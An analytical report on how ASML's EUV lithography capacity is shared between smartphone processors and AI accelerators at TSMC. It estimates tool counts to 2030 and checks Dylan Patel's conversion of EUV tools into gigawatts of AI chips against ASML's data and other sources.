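# How EUV lithography capacity is divided between AI accelerators and smartphone chips, and what that means for AI scaling

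## Why phones and AI chips need the same machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for it. Chipmakers use them for the main processors in recent smartphones, for modern memory chips, and for AI accelerators, the data-centre chips on which companies train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are accelerators.

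Phone and AI chips therefore share one supply of machines. For about a decade, phone processors filled most of each new generation of chipmaking capacity. AI accelerators have since taken over much of that capacity, which accounts for part of the recent growth in AI computing power.

### How a chip gets its layers

A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across that each yield many chips. The fab builds up the circuits layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the ones below it to within nanometres.

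For each layer, the fab first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The wafer then goes into a lithography tool, which ASML describes as essentially a projection system. The light picks up the layer's pattern from a mask, a kind of stencil at four times the final size, and the optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The tool prints one rectangular field, moves the wafer, prints the same field beside the first, and repeats this until it has covered the wafer. One pass over a whole wafer is called an exposure. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material and, for some layers, fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. The full sequence takes thousands of steps, according to ASML's *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps*.

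Most layers do not need EUV. Fabs print the coarser ones with deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, an older type that uses longer wavelengths. The wavelength largely sets how fine a pattern a tool can print. The DUV machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* uses 193 nm light and resolves features down to about 38 nm. The standard type of EUV tool, known as low-NA, resolves 13 nm, which ASML's *EUV lithography systems* calls "unreachable" with DUV. (NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A newer type, High-NA, resolves 8 nm.)

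A single DUV exposure can't print features this fine, but a fab can produce them with multi-patterning, which splits one layer's pattern over several masks and prints them one after another. Multi-patterning can make chips at the 7 nm generation and even at 5 nm, but it quickly becomes expensive. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the number of patterning steps for a 7 nm chip at up to 34. One EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV cycles at 7 nm and produces sharper edges, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. Fabs therefore reserve EUV for the layers where DUV multi-patterning would be worst.

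The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips discussed in this report, names its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, for 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. These names are only labels, since the EUV tools that print N3 resolve 13 nm. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an N3 wafer goes through about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. Tom's Hardware gives a looser figure of "a handful" of EUV layers at this node, but agrees that most layers use DUV. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) points out that the first version of N3, called N3B, needed far more EUV layers than its successor, N3E. Any conversion of EUV time into wafers therefore depends on the version.

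### From ASML to the phone and the data centre

ASML sells dozens of EUV tools a year to very few fab owners. Semiconductor Engineering lists five that run EUV in high volume: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A sixth, Rapidus in Japan, plans to start volume production in 2027. SK Hynix and Micron make memory. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips, while TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

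The next link is the chip designer. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm own no fabs and buy finished wafers from a foundry. They sell to companies that fill data centres with accelerators or put processors into phones. Apple designs the processors for its own phones, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, so these companies hold both places in the chain.

Phone makers and cloud companies both order chips from TSMC, and they compete for its capacity because new capacity comes slowly. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. Until new fabs are finished, the quickest way for an AI company to get more wafers is to get ones that would otherwise have gone to another customer.

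### One node for a small chip and a very large one

AI accelerators are much larger than phone chips. An EUV tool can print a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, so the largest die (single piece of silicon) it can produce from one mask is 858 mm². Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, joins two "reticle limited" dies in one package (a reticle is a mask), with a total of 336 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives the size of each die as around 800 mm². *Apple A19 Pro die shot showcases smaller profile chip* (Ganti, 2025) reports that the A19 Pro, the processor in Apple's best 2025 phones, measures 98.6 mm². One Rubin therefore takes about sixteen times as much silicon as one A19 Pro.

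The difference hardly affects the lithography tool. A designer of small chips puts several copies side by side on one mask, and by area a full field has room for eight A19 Pros. The tool steps across the wafer the same way for both kinds of chip and exposes the same set of layers. Rubin and the A19 Pro even share a version of the node, since Ganti lists the phone chip as N3P and Chiam and colleagues give N3P as the basis of Rubin. A wafer of either takes roughly the same EUV time. Analysts therefore count capacity in wafers and exposures, and convert these to chips only at the end.

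Phone and accelerator designers also both have reason to want the newest node they can get. Smaller transistors use less energy for the same work, and more of them fit into a given area. A phone runs on a battery in a thin case with no fan. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the sustained power budget of the iPhone 17 Pro's processor at 5 to 7 watts, so Apple can add performance only by getting more out of each watt. An accelerator draws far more power, but it already fills the printable area, so its designer can add transistors only by using a denser node or putting more dies in the package. The data centre's power supply also sets a limit.

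The similarity ends with the finished wafer, because an accelerator also needs HBM, a stacked memory, and a kind of packaging that phone processors do not use. Kundojjala and colleagues note that Apple and Nvidia do not currently compete for the same packaging lines. A wafer that a phone company gives up is useful to an AI company only if the memory and packaging are also available.

### How AI accelerators came to N3

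Until recently, accelerators ran a node behind phone chips, so the two mostly did not compete for the same capacity. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple has taken more than half of TSMC's capacity on each new node at launch, and sometimes nearly all of it, since the 20 nm node in 2014. This suited both companies. Many of the chips on a new process's early wafers do not work, and someone has to pay for those wafers while the foundry improves the process. Apple had the money and the volume, and TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years ahead. Phone chips also suit a new process because they are small, so each defect ruins less silicon. Nvidia and other accelerator designers moved to each node later, after phone chip orders had paid for fixing its early problems.

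N3 began the same way. It brought in its first revenue in 2023, and Apple filled more than 70% of the node, with Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel among the other early customers. In 2026 the main accelerator families moved to it. The table lists the N3 products that Chiam and colleagues name.

| Designer | Products on N3 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | A17 to A19; M3 to M5 | iPhones; Macs |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8 Elite series | Phones |
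| MediaTek | Dimensity processors | Phones |
| Intel | Lunar Lake, Arrow Lake | PCs |
| Nvidia | Rubin, with its Vera CPU and network chips | AI data centres |
| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | AI data centres |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | AI data centres |
| AMD | MI350X; part of MI400 | AI data centres |
| Meta | MTIA | AI data centres |

Google's TPU v7 was already in production on N3 in 2025, and AMD had also moved early. Most of the change comes from Nvidia, which is moving to N3 with Rubin; its previous generation, Blackwell, uses an older process. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year, counting the host processors and network chips that go with the accelerators, and they modelled 86% for 2027. Both figures come from a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, observed in October that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales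 up to the end of July. This is consistent with the estimate, since wafers enter the fab months before the product is sold. But production has ramped up late in the year, so the 2026 figure depends heavily on the second half.

Some of the fall in phones' share of N3 also comes from their usual move to the next node. In September 2026, Apple announced the A20 Pro, a 2 nm chip for its new top phones (Apple, 2026). It is the company's first 2 nm phone chip and followed the M6 for Macs in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro*. Phone chips on N2 still need EUV exposures, so their move has freed N3 wafers for AI without freeing the same amount of EUV time. The N3 percentages alone therefore overstate AI's gain in EUV capacity.

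Phone chips will face more competition from AI accelerators on N2 than they did on earlier nodes. AMD is using N2 for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's share of N2 and the closely related A16 to be 48%, which would be the first time in a decade that Apple does not dominate a new TSMC node. They expect its share to recover to 67% on the node after that.

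All these shares come from SemiAnalysis, which employs Patel and published both articles, so their agreement is weak evidence. The direction has better support, because the journalist Tim Culpan, in Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, also describes Apple as a major buyer of N2 that may have to fight for capacity over the next year or two.

### Sustained scaling and the ceiling on AI's share

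The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Sustained scaling means that AI compute keeps growing near the recent rate for several years. This is a demanding standard, since three years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply the starting level by about 16.

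The growth rate is for computing power, which can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips are more powerful. Better designs therefore account for part of the growth, and the rest has to come from more wafers.

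It also matters whether "AI compute" means the amount produced in a year or the total in use, because fab capacity limits yearly production directly but the total only with a delay. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia accelerator. When production grows at a steady rate, the total grows at the same rate, but when production growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than production for some time. Suppose that production has long grown 2.5-fold a year and that no chip ever retires. The last two years' output then makes up 84% of the total, which fits the remark in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* that two years of shipments would be a large majority of it. If production then stopped growing, the total would still rise by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in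 the third.

Moving existing capacity from other chips to AI can raise yearly AI chip production only so far, because AI's share cannot exceed 100%. If AI already has a share *s*, taking the rest multiplies its output by 1/*s*. From 60%, that is a factor of 1.67, or less than seven months of growth at the recent rate. From 86%, it is 1.16, or about two months. These shares are for N3, which is only one of the nodes that use EUV, so the results show the scale of the effect and are not a forecast. Patel says it is already "sort of impossible" for more capacity to slide from phones and PCs to AI, though his own firm's figures show about 40% of N3 output still going to other uses in 2026. That remainder is shrinking, and once it is gone, growth will have to come from more EUV tools, more wafers from each tool, or more computing power from each wafer.

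An analyst can estimate how many gigawatts of AI accelerators EUV capacity could support. The calculation starts with the EUV tools already in fabs and the number ASML can add each year. Multiplying the number of tools by working hours and by throughput, the wafers a tool exposes per hour, gives the exposures available in a year. Dividing that by the logic and memory exposures needed for one gigawatt of accelerators, as many as a data centre drawing one gigawatt can run, gives the maximum if AI used all the capacity. The analyst then applies AI's actual share, considers how far fab owners will let it rise and whether another component will run short first, and projects the result year by year. Patel's interview includes a quick version of this calculation that, for simplicity, leaves out improvements in the tools.

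## Counting EUV tools and how fast their number can grow

The calculation starts with counting the EUV tools. ASML reports its sales every year, so additions are easy to track, but the number already in fabs is less certain.

### How many tools fabs have now

Patel said in March 2026 that TSMC and the rest of the industry had about 250 to 300 EUV tools. He did not explain how he got that range, but ASML's figures can be used as a rough check.

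ASML shipped its 100th EUV system in 2020, according to its company history. *Financial performance*, a part of ASML's 2025 annual report, gives sales of 44 EUV systems in 2024 and 48 in 2025. *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021), a news report on Optics.org, gives sales of 31 systems in 2020 and says that ASML expected its EUV revenue to grow by about 30% in 2021. At 2020 prices, that would be about 40 systems. If ASML sold 40 to 44 systems a year from 2021 to 2023, it had shipped between 310 and 325 by the end of 2025.

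This is more than Patel's range, but it includes tools that no one would count as production capacity today. AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* (2020) reports shipments of 18 tools in 2018 and 26 in 2019. Adding the 31 from 2020 gives 75, so about 25 of the first hundred shipped before 2018. ASML's *Strategic report* dates the first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing to 2018, which suggests that the earlier tools were mostly for development. Six of the systems sold in 2024 and 2025 were High-NA tools, which fab owners are only beginning to use in production. Without these two groups, the count is roughly 280 to 295.

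The check depends on a guess about three of the years, so it can't give the number to within ten or twenty tools. It does support Patel's range, with the true figure probably in the upper half. The middle of the range, 275, is a reasonable and slightly cautious starting point for the start of 2026.

### What ASML has shipped and what it plans

The 48 systems in 2025 comprised 44 low-NA and 4 High-NA tools, and the 44 systems in 2024 comprised 42 low-NA and 2 High-NA tools. ASML's forecasts for later years cover only low-NA tools, so comparing them with the 2025 total understates growth. For example, Reuters reported in April 2026 that ASML would ship 60 low-NA tools in 2026, 25% more than in 2025 (reposted on the SemiWiki forum as *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders*, Nenni, 2026). The 25% figure uses all 48 systems as the baseline, but the increase over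 the 44 low-NA tools would be 36%.

ASML has since raised the 2026 figure and raised its plans for later years by more. The table shows the changes over seven months.

| Forecast or plan (2026) | Tools in 2026 | Tools in 2027 | Tools in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | On the way to just over 100 in 2030 |
| ASML, April | 60 | 80 | No figure |
| ASML, July | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
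| ASML, October | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study |

In July, ASML (2026) put its low-NA capacity for 2026 at around 65 tools. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts these percentages to totals of 85 tools for 2027 and 110 for 2028, the same numbers ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, used on the investor call.

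Three months later, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quoted ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that supply "as currently planned" for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. ASML was therefore looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%. Fouquet's tone had changed since April, when he said several times that ASML would not be the bottleneck in building AI capacity, according to a forum member's summary of that month's investor call.

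These figures are planned production capacity, and the 2027 figure is firmer than the 2028 one. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, report that by July customers had booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027. For 2028, ASML had many orders but fewer than 110. Dassen said on the July call that the company was preparing anyway because the signals from customers were so strong (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

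By October some customers also wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that customers who are interested in ordering have not yet bought anything, and that they can still change the forecasts on which ASML bases its expected shortfall. Outsiders also have less data to check these forecasts against, because ASML no longer reports the value of its new orders, as heise online's *Lithography systems* noted in April 2026. ASML ended 2025 with orders worth €38.8 billion for all its products.

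So far, ASML's long-range forecasts have been too low. In November 2024 it told investors that its yearly sales could reach €44 billion to €60 billion by 2030. In January 2026 it expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for that year. By October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion, the bottom of its range for 2030. ASML will not update its long-range forecast until an investor day in June 2027, so there is no official figure for EUV tools in 2029 or 2030.

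Patel's forecast for the end of the decade also looks too low now. He expected ASML to make a little over 100 tools a year by then "even under very aggressive supply chain expansion", but ASML's July plan would reach 110 in 2028, two years sooner. His figure of 70 for 2026 looks slightly high compared with ASML's 65, although he did not say whether he was counting High-NA tools, and a few of those would account for most of the difference.

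### Why output rises slowly

Going from 44 low-NA tools in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would mean 2.5 times as many in three years. This is fast for such a machine, but demand is growing faster, and ASML cannot simply order more parts.

Optics are probably the tightest limit on EUV tool production. EUV light does not pass through glass, so the tool has to guide and focus it with mirrors. ASML buys all its optics from Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, and says in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography systems it can produce. Patel estimates that each tool has about 18 mirrors, so building 65 tools a year takes nearly 1,200 mirrors and building 110 takes nearly 2,000. He calls the work of making them "quite artisanal". Each mirror carries a stack of extremely thin layers, and a defect in the layers or a small error in the curve makes it useless.

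The optics also differ between models. Dassen said in July that ASML would more or less stop building the NXE:3600D, an older low-NA tool that customers still bought, because Zeiss was running out of the optics for it. ASML therefore can't make up for a shortage of new tools by building more of an old design.

The light source comes from Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns. The source releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. A mirror collects the light and directs it into the rest of the optics.

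The rest of the main system consists of two moving stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer. They travel in opposite directions while the tool scans a field, and Patel puts their acceleration at about nine times gravity. The layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. Errors in the parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than a nanometre. ASML makes the mask stage in Connecticut and the wafer stage in Europe.

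All of this requires people who are hard to find. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics. ASML says in its annual report that engineers with the right skills are scarce and usually not found in other industries, and that new employees take longer to learn the job as the machines become more complex. Its suppliers have the same difficulty. Having more tools in the field also requires more engineers to install, service and upgrade them.

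ASML assembles and tests an EUV tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on several planes, and then reassembles and retests it, a process that Patel says takes many months. To save time, ASML has used "fast shipments", in which some of the final testing happens at the customer's fab. It usually books the revenue only once the customer has accepted the tool, so the number of tools shipped in a year can differ from the number sold. According to heise online, chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after the tools are delivered. Most tools that ASML ships in 2028 will therefore affect chip supply in 2029 and later.

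Suppliers also have reasons to be cautious. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and many EUV parts come from only one of them. To produce more, a supplier has to put up buildings, get permits, buy equipment and train staff, and it loses money if orders then fall. The industry has a long history of slumps. Even with AI demand surging, the number of DUV tools ASML sold fell by a quarter in 2025, from 374 to 279. ASML lists both failing to meet demand and having too much capacity among its risks.

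A cut is also slow to reverse. During the first year of the Covid pandemic, ASML reduced its orders from suppliers. Demand turned out to be strong, but in January 2021 Dassen said those smaller orders would be the limiting factor for that year's output.

Patel thinks the same caution now holds back growth throughout the supply chain. In his account, the AI companies know how much computing power they want, Nvidia plans for a bit less, and each company further up the chain plans for less again, so ASML and Zeiss end up planning for a hundred tools a year when a couple of hundred are needed. This is plausible but hard to verify, and ASML's plans have changed a good deal since he said it.

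ASML is more optimistic. On the July call, Fouquet said the company could fit both 30% increases into its existing sites by making better use of its clean rooms. Dassen added that the 85 tools for 2027 reflected a balance of supply and demand at the time, and that ASML would look again at its supply chain if customers asked for considerably more.

The record of 2026 supports them to some extent. ASML found room for five more tools within three months of its April forecast, and 65 tools would be 48% more than it sold in 2025. It also used this method in early 2021, when it was raising EUV capacity mainly by shortening the time each tool took to build. But clean room space at ASML was only one of the limits. Zeiss needs its own space and staff. Dassen said in April that ASML was working closely with Zeiss to raise output, but the July assurance was about ASML's own sites. It also covered two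 30% increases, and ASML has been looking for more than that since October. The 2027 plan therefore looks solid and 110 tools in 2028 looks achievable, but anything much higher before 2029 would require suppliers to have started expanding well before the orders arrived.

### The number of tools to 2030

With 275 tools at the start of 2026, ASML's July plan would bring the total to 340 by the end of that year, 425 by the end of 2027 and 535 by the end of 2028, which is growth of about 25% a year.

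Any estimate for 2029 and 2030 requires an assumption about output, so the table compares three paths. The first is Patel's forecast, in which yearly output rises in even steps from 80 tools in 2027 to 100 in 2030. The second follows ASML's July plan and then holds output at 110 tools a year. In the third, output keeps growing by 30% a year after 2028, reaching 143 tools in 2029 and 186 in 2030.

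| End of year | Patel's forecast | July plan, then 110 a year | July plan, then 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| 2026 | 345 | 340 | 340 |
| 2027 | 425 | 425 | 425 |
| 2028 | 510 | 535 | 535 |
| 2029 | 605 | 645 | 680 |
| 2030 | 705 | 755 | 865 |

Patel's own total for 2030 was about 700, so his numbers are consistent. His total for the end of 2027 also matches ASML's plan exactly, because his higher figure for 2026 cancels out his lower one for 2027. After that, the paths separate slowly. In the third path, ASML makes 86% more tools in 2030 than Patel expected, but the total is only 23% higher than his. A late increase in production can't change the total much, because most of the tools that will be running in 2030 already exist or are part of plans that ASML has announced.

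In the second path, ASML's output stops growing. The total number of tools still rises, but by only 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030. To keep the total growing at 25%, ASML would have to ship about 134 tools in 2029 and 167 in 2030. A single increase to 110 tools a year would therefore not be enough to maintain the current growth rate, because ASML would have to expand its output every year.

Even at 25% a year, the number of EUV tools would only nearly double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2028. AI computing power would grow about 16-fold over the same period at its recent rate, so additional tools can supply only a small part of that growth.

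An error in the starting number of tools matters little. If it were 300 instead of 275, every total would be 25 higher, and growth in 2026 would be 22% instead of 24%.

Missed targets are a bigger risk, since ASML can have the capacity to build a tool and still ship it late. AnandTech reports that ASML shipped 18 tools in 2018 against a target of 20, and 26 in 2019 against a target of 30, missing the second target because of supply problems with a new model. It planned 35 for 2020 and sold 31. It fell short by 10% to 13% each year. If ASML fell 10% short in all three years of its July plan, the total at the end of 2028 would be about 510 instead of 535. ASML could also ship more than planned, as it did in 2026, and 20 extra tools in 2028 would bring the total to 555.

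The table also assumes that fab owners never retire a tool. This is reasonable while capacity is so scarce, and Patel expects old tools to stay in use, but the first production tools will be more than ten years old by 2030. If fab owners had retired the 75 or so tools that ASML shipped from 2018 to 2020 by then, the second path would end at 680 tools instead of 755.

A tool that arrives in December adds almost nothing to that year's output, so estimates of how many wafers fabs could process in a year should use the average number of tools during that year. Under ASML's July plan, that average is about 308 in 2026, 383 in 2027 and 480 in 2028. These figures still slightly overstate capacity because each tool takes months to install.

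The largest omission, which works in the opposite direction, is that a simple count treats a tool from 2019 as equal to one from 2027, although the newer one exposes many more wafers an hour. Dassen said in July that ASML's 30% increase in tools for 2027 would be worth about 45% in wafer capacity, because the slower NXE:3600D drops out of the mix. Fab owners are also speeding up the tools they already have. Many of the upgrades are now mainly software and take little machine time to install, according to an interview that ASML (2026) published in July. In October, Dassen said in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that he expected revenue from servicing and upgrading installed tools to grow by around 50% in 2026, up from the "over 30%" he had forecast three months earlier. The capacity to expose wafers is therefore growing faster than the 25% a year in the table.

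## Converting EUV tool time into AI accelerators and phone chips

The arithmetic in Patel's conversion from tools to gigawatts is internally consistent, but the figures it uses for tool speed and the number of N3 wafers could each be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Patel's calculation

A gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, according to Patel. At about 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million exposures. Patel says the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, but he does not show the calculation for them.

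Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* uses estimates from the chip site WikiChip to put the first version of N3 at about 25 EUV layers, 80% more than N5, which implies about 14 for N5. ASML's figure for DRAM in 2025 is 5 exposures, according to *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024).

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
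| N5 | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 |
| All | 231,000 | | 2,034,000 |

The total matches Patel's, and memory takes up about 42% of the EUV time needed for an AI system. Each DRAM wafer needs few EUV exposures, but a gigawatt requires three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers, partly because HBM stores fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM.

Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and is running 90% of the time:

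75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 tools running for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. The same tools can make another gigawatt of chips the next year. The 700 tools he projects for 2030 could make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used for AI and none for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of that output.

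Patel puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, and the price of the 3.5 EUV tools needed to supply it with chips at only about $1.2 billion.

### How many wafers a tool really exposes

Patel's 75 wafers an hour looks very low next to ASML's ratings. In April 2026, ASML raised the rating of its main current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the NXE:3800F, will be rated at 260, and ASML expects to reach 330 by 2031. Patel left out improvements in throughput, but even ASML's 2018 model was rated at 112.

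Real output is much lower than the ratings. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a conference presentation from ASML, reports that the company's production EUV tools had exposed a total of 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022. During 2022 the total number of tools shipped rose from 127 to 181, so the average tool made about 340,000 exposures that year. At 90% uptime, that is 43 wafers an hour, well below Patel's figure.

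The best tools exposed far more wafers than the average. Fifty-one of them exposed more than half a million wafers each in 2022. One, an NXE:3600D, averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or about 121 an hour. Even in that record week, it reached only about three-quarters of its rated 160 wafers an hour.

Part of the gap comes from the dose, the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. ASML rates its tools at a dose of 30 millijoules. Finer patterns generally need more, because light arrives as separate photons and too few of them cause random errors. A higher dose requires either a stronger light source or more time. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) reports that ASML has made the source stronger with each model, but not by enough to keep up with the doses chipmakers need. With the same light source, doubling the dose doubles the exposure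 time but cuts throughput by less than half, because the tool also spends time loading, aligning and moving wafers.

Downtime explains less. According to a SemiWiki forum post, tin from the light source builds up on the collector mirror, and removing it takes a few days every couple of weeks. This alone would exceed the 10% downtime Patel allows, so the post probably describes older tools. ASML's new High-NA tools were available 84% of the time in July 2026. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year, the level customers need for mass production, and 93% in the longer term. Any availability between 84% and 93% would leave Patel's result between 3.3 and 3.6 tools per gigawatt.

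Uptime also includes hours when a tool is ready to run but produces nothing, for example because the previous step is late and there is no wafer to expose. The average for 2022 is lower still because Maas and colleagues count tools from the day they ship, and a new tool takes months to install.

But output per tool has risen quickly. The same ASML data imply about 150,000 exposures per tool in 2019, less than half the 2022 figure. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC doubled its daily wafers per tool between 2019 and 2023 by adjusting the dose and the photoresist. TSMC also made the protective films over its masks last four times as long. Newer models have helped too. ASML (2025) expected its leading customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new tools. A fleet-wide average of 75 wafers an hour in 2026 would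 be 74% higher than in 2022, which is plausible.

For a new tool in a busy fab, 75 wafers an hour is probably too low. ASML's planning rule was once that a fab needs one tool per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafers it starts in a month. The SemiWiki post quotes this rule, and Live in the Future dates it to 2018. The rule works out to 540,000 exposures a year from a tool rated at 112 wafers an hour. If output rose in proportion to the rating, an NXE:3800E would make about 1.1 million, or 140 wafers an hour at 90% uptime. Live in the Future raises the rule only to between 55,000 and 60,000 wafers a month, or roughly 85 to 90 an hour, without explaining how it derives those figures. Doses have gone up since 2018, so the real figure is probably between these hourly estimates.

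The table shows how much the speed matters, using Patel's 2 million exposures per gigawatt and his 700 tools.

| Wafers an hour, at 90% uptime | Exposures per tool per year | Tools per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (average in 2022) | 340,000 | 5.9 | 119 |
| 75 (Patel) | 591,000 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 150 | 1,183,000 | 1.7 | 414 |
| 220 | 1,734,000 | 1.2 | 607 |

The row for 75 is a fair guess for the average tool now, and the row for 150 is close to the best a fab could expect from a new one. The last row is unrealistic, because even an NXE:3800E that ran at three-quarters of its rating all year, as the record tool did for one week, would make only about 1.5 million exposures.

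The average will also rise more slowly than the ratings because older tools stay in use. About 20% of the EUV tools ASML ships in 2026 are still NXE:3600Ds, and the NXE:3800F will not reach full volume until 2028, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026).

### Layers, yield and memory

Live in the Future gives about 25 EUV layers for N3B, about 19 for N3E and 20 to 22 for N2. It attributes the drop from 25 to 19 to TSMC replacing three double exposures with single ones, but that would remove only three exposures, so these counts are approximate. Rubin uses N3P, a refinement of N3E, so Patel's figure of 20 is reasonable.

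The number of wafers needed also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If Rubin's yield rose from 60% to 80%, Nvidia would need a quarter fewer N3 wafers for the same number of GPUs. EUV time would fall by less than a quarter, because better yield on N3 would not reduce the number of DRAM wafers. Patel does not say what yield he assumes.

Memory could change the result in the other direction. Van Gerven reports that ASML expects DRAM to need 7 to 10 exposures by 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA tools. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps Patel's figures for speed and uptime.

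| Change | Exposures per gigawatt | Tools per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 million | 3.4 |
| 19 EUV exposures per N3 wafer (N3E) | 1.98 million | 3.3 |
| 25 EUV exposures per N3 wafer (N3B) | 2.31 million | 3.9 |
| A quarter fewer N3 wafers | 1.76 million | 3.0 |
| Half as many N3 wafers | 1.48 million | 2.5 |
| 7 exposures per DRAM wafer | 2.37 million | 4.0 |
| 10 exposures per DRAM wafer | 2.88 million | 4.9 |

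This calculation hardly changes between N3E and N3P, but it does change with the number of EUV exposures future DRAM needs. At 10 exposures per DRAM wafer, memory would take more EUV time than all the logic chips in the system.

### Are there really 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt?

The number of N3 wafers is the hardest of Patel's inputs to verify. One check comes from Chiam and colleagues, who estimate that about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of those planned for phones in 2026, would be enough for about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, those wafers would correspond to about 2 gigawatts, or 2.8 kilowatts per GPU.

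This amount of power is plausible. *Terafab*, by former ASML engineer fernandovd, gives 1.67 kilowatts per GPU for a rack of Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, counting the other chips in the rack. Rubin is a more powerful chip, and a data centre also needs electricity for cooling and other equipment. But both figures come from SemiAnalysis and may be based on the same model.

According to SemiAnalysis's figures, one N3 wafer is enough for 6.4 Rubin GPUs, but counting the dies that fit on a wafer gives nearly four times as many. Fernandovd calculates that a wafer holds 69 dies of around 800 mm², about the size of a Rubin die. At a 70% yield, 48 of them work, and with two in each GPU, that makes 24 GPUs per wafer.

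Some of the difference must come from the other N3 chips in the system. Chiam and colleagues list the Vera processor, the switches that connect the GPUs, and chips for the optical links. These seem unlikely to account for all of it, though. A gigawatt can power about 350,000 GPUs at 2.8 kilowatts each, and their dies would fill fewer than 15,000 wafers at 70% yield. The supporting chips would then have to fill the other 40,000. Alternatively, Rubin's yield could be very low in its first year, but it would have to be below 20% for the GPU dies alone to use 55,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis may have good reasons for its number, since it tracks wafer orders through the supply chain, but neither Patel nor Chiam and colleagues break it down.

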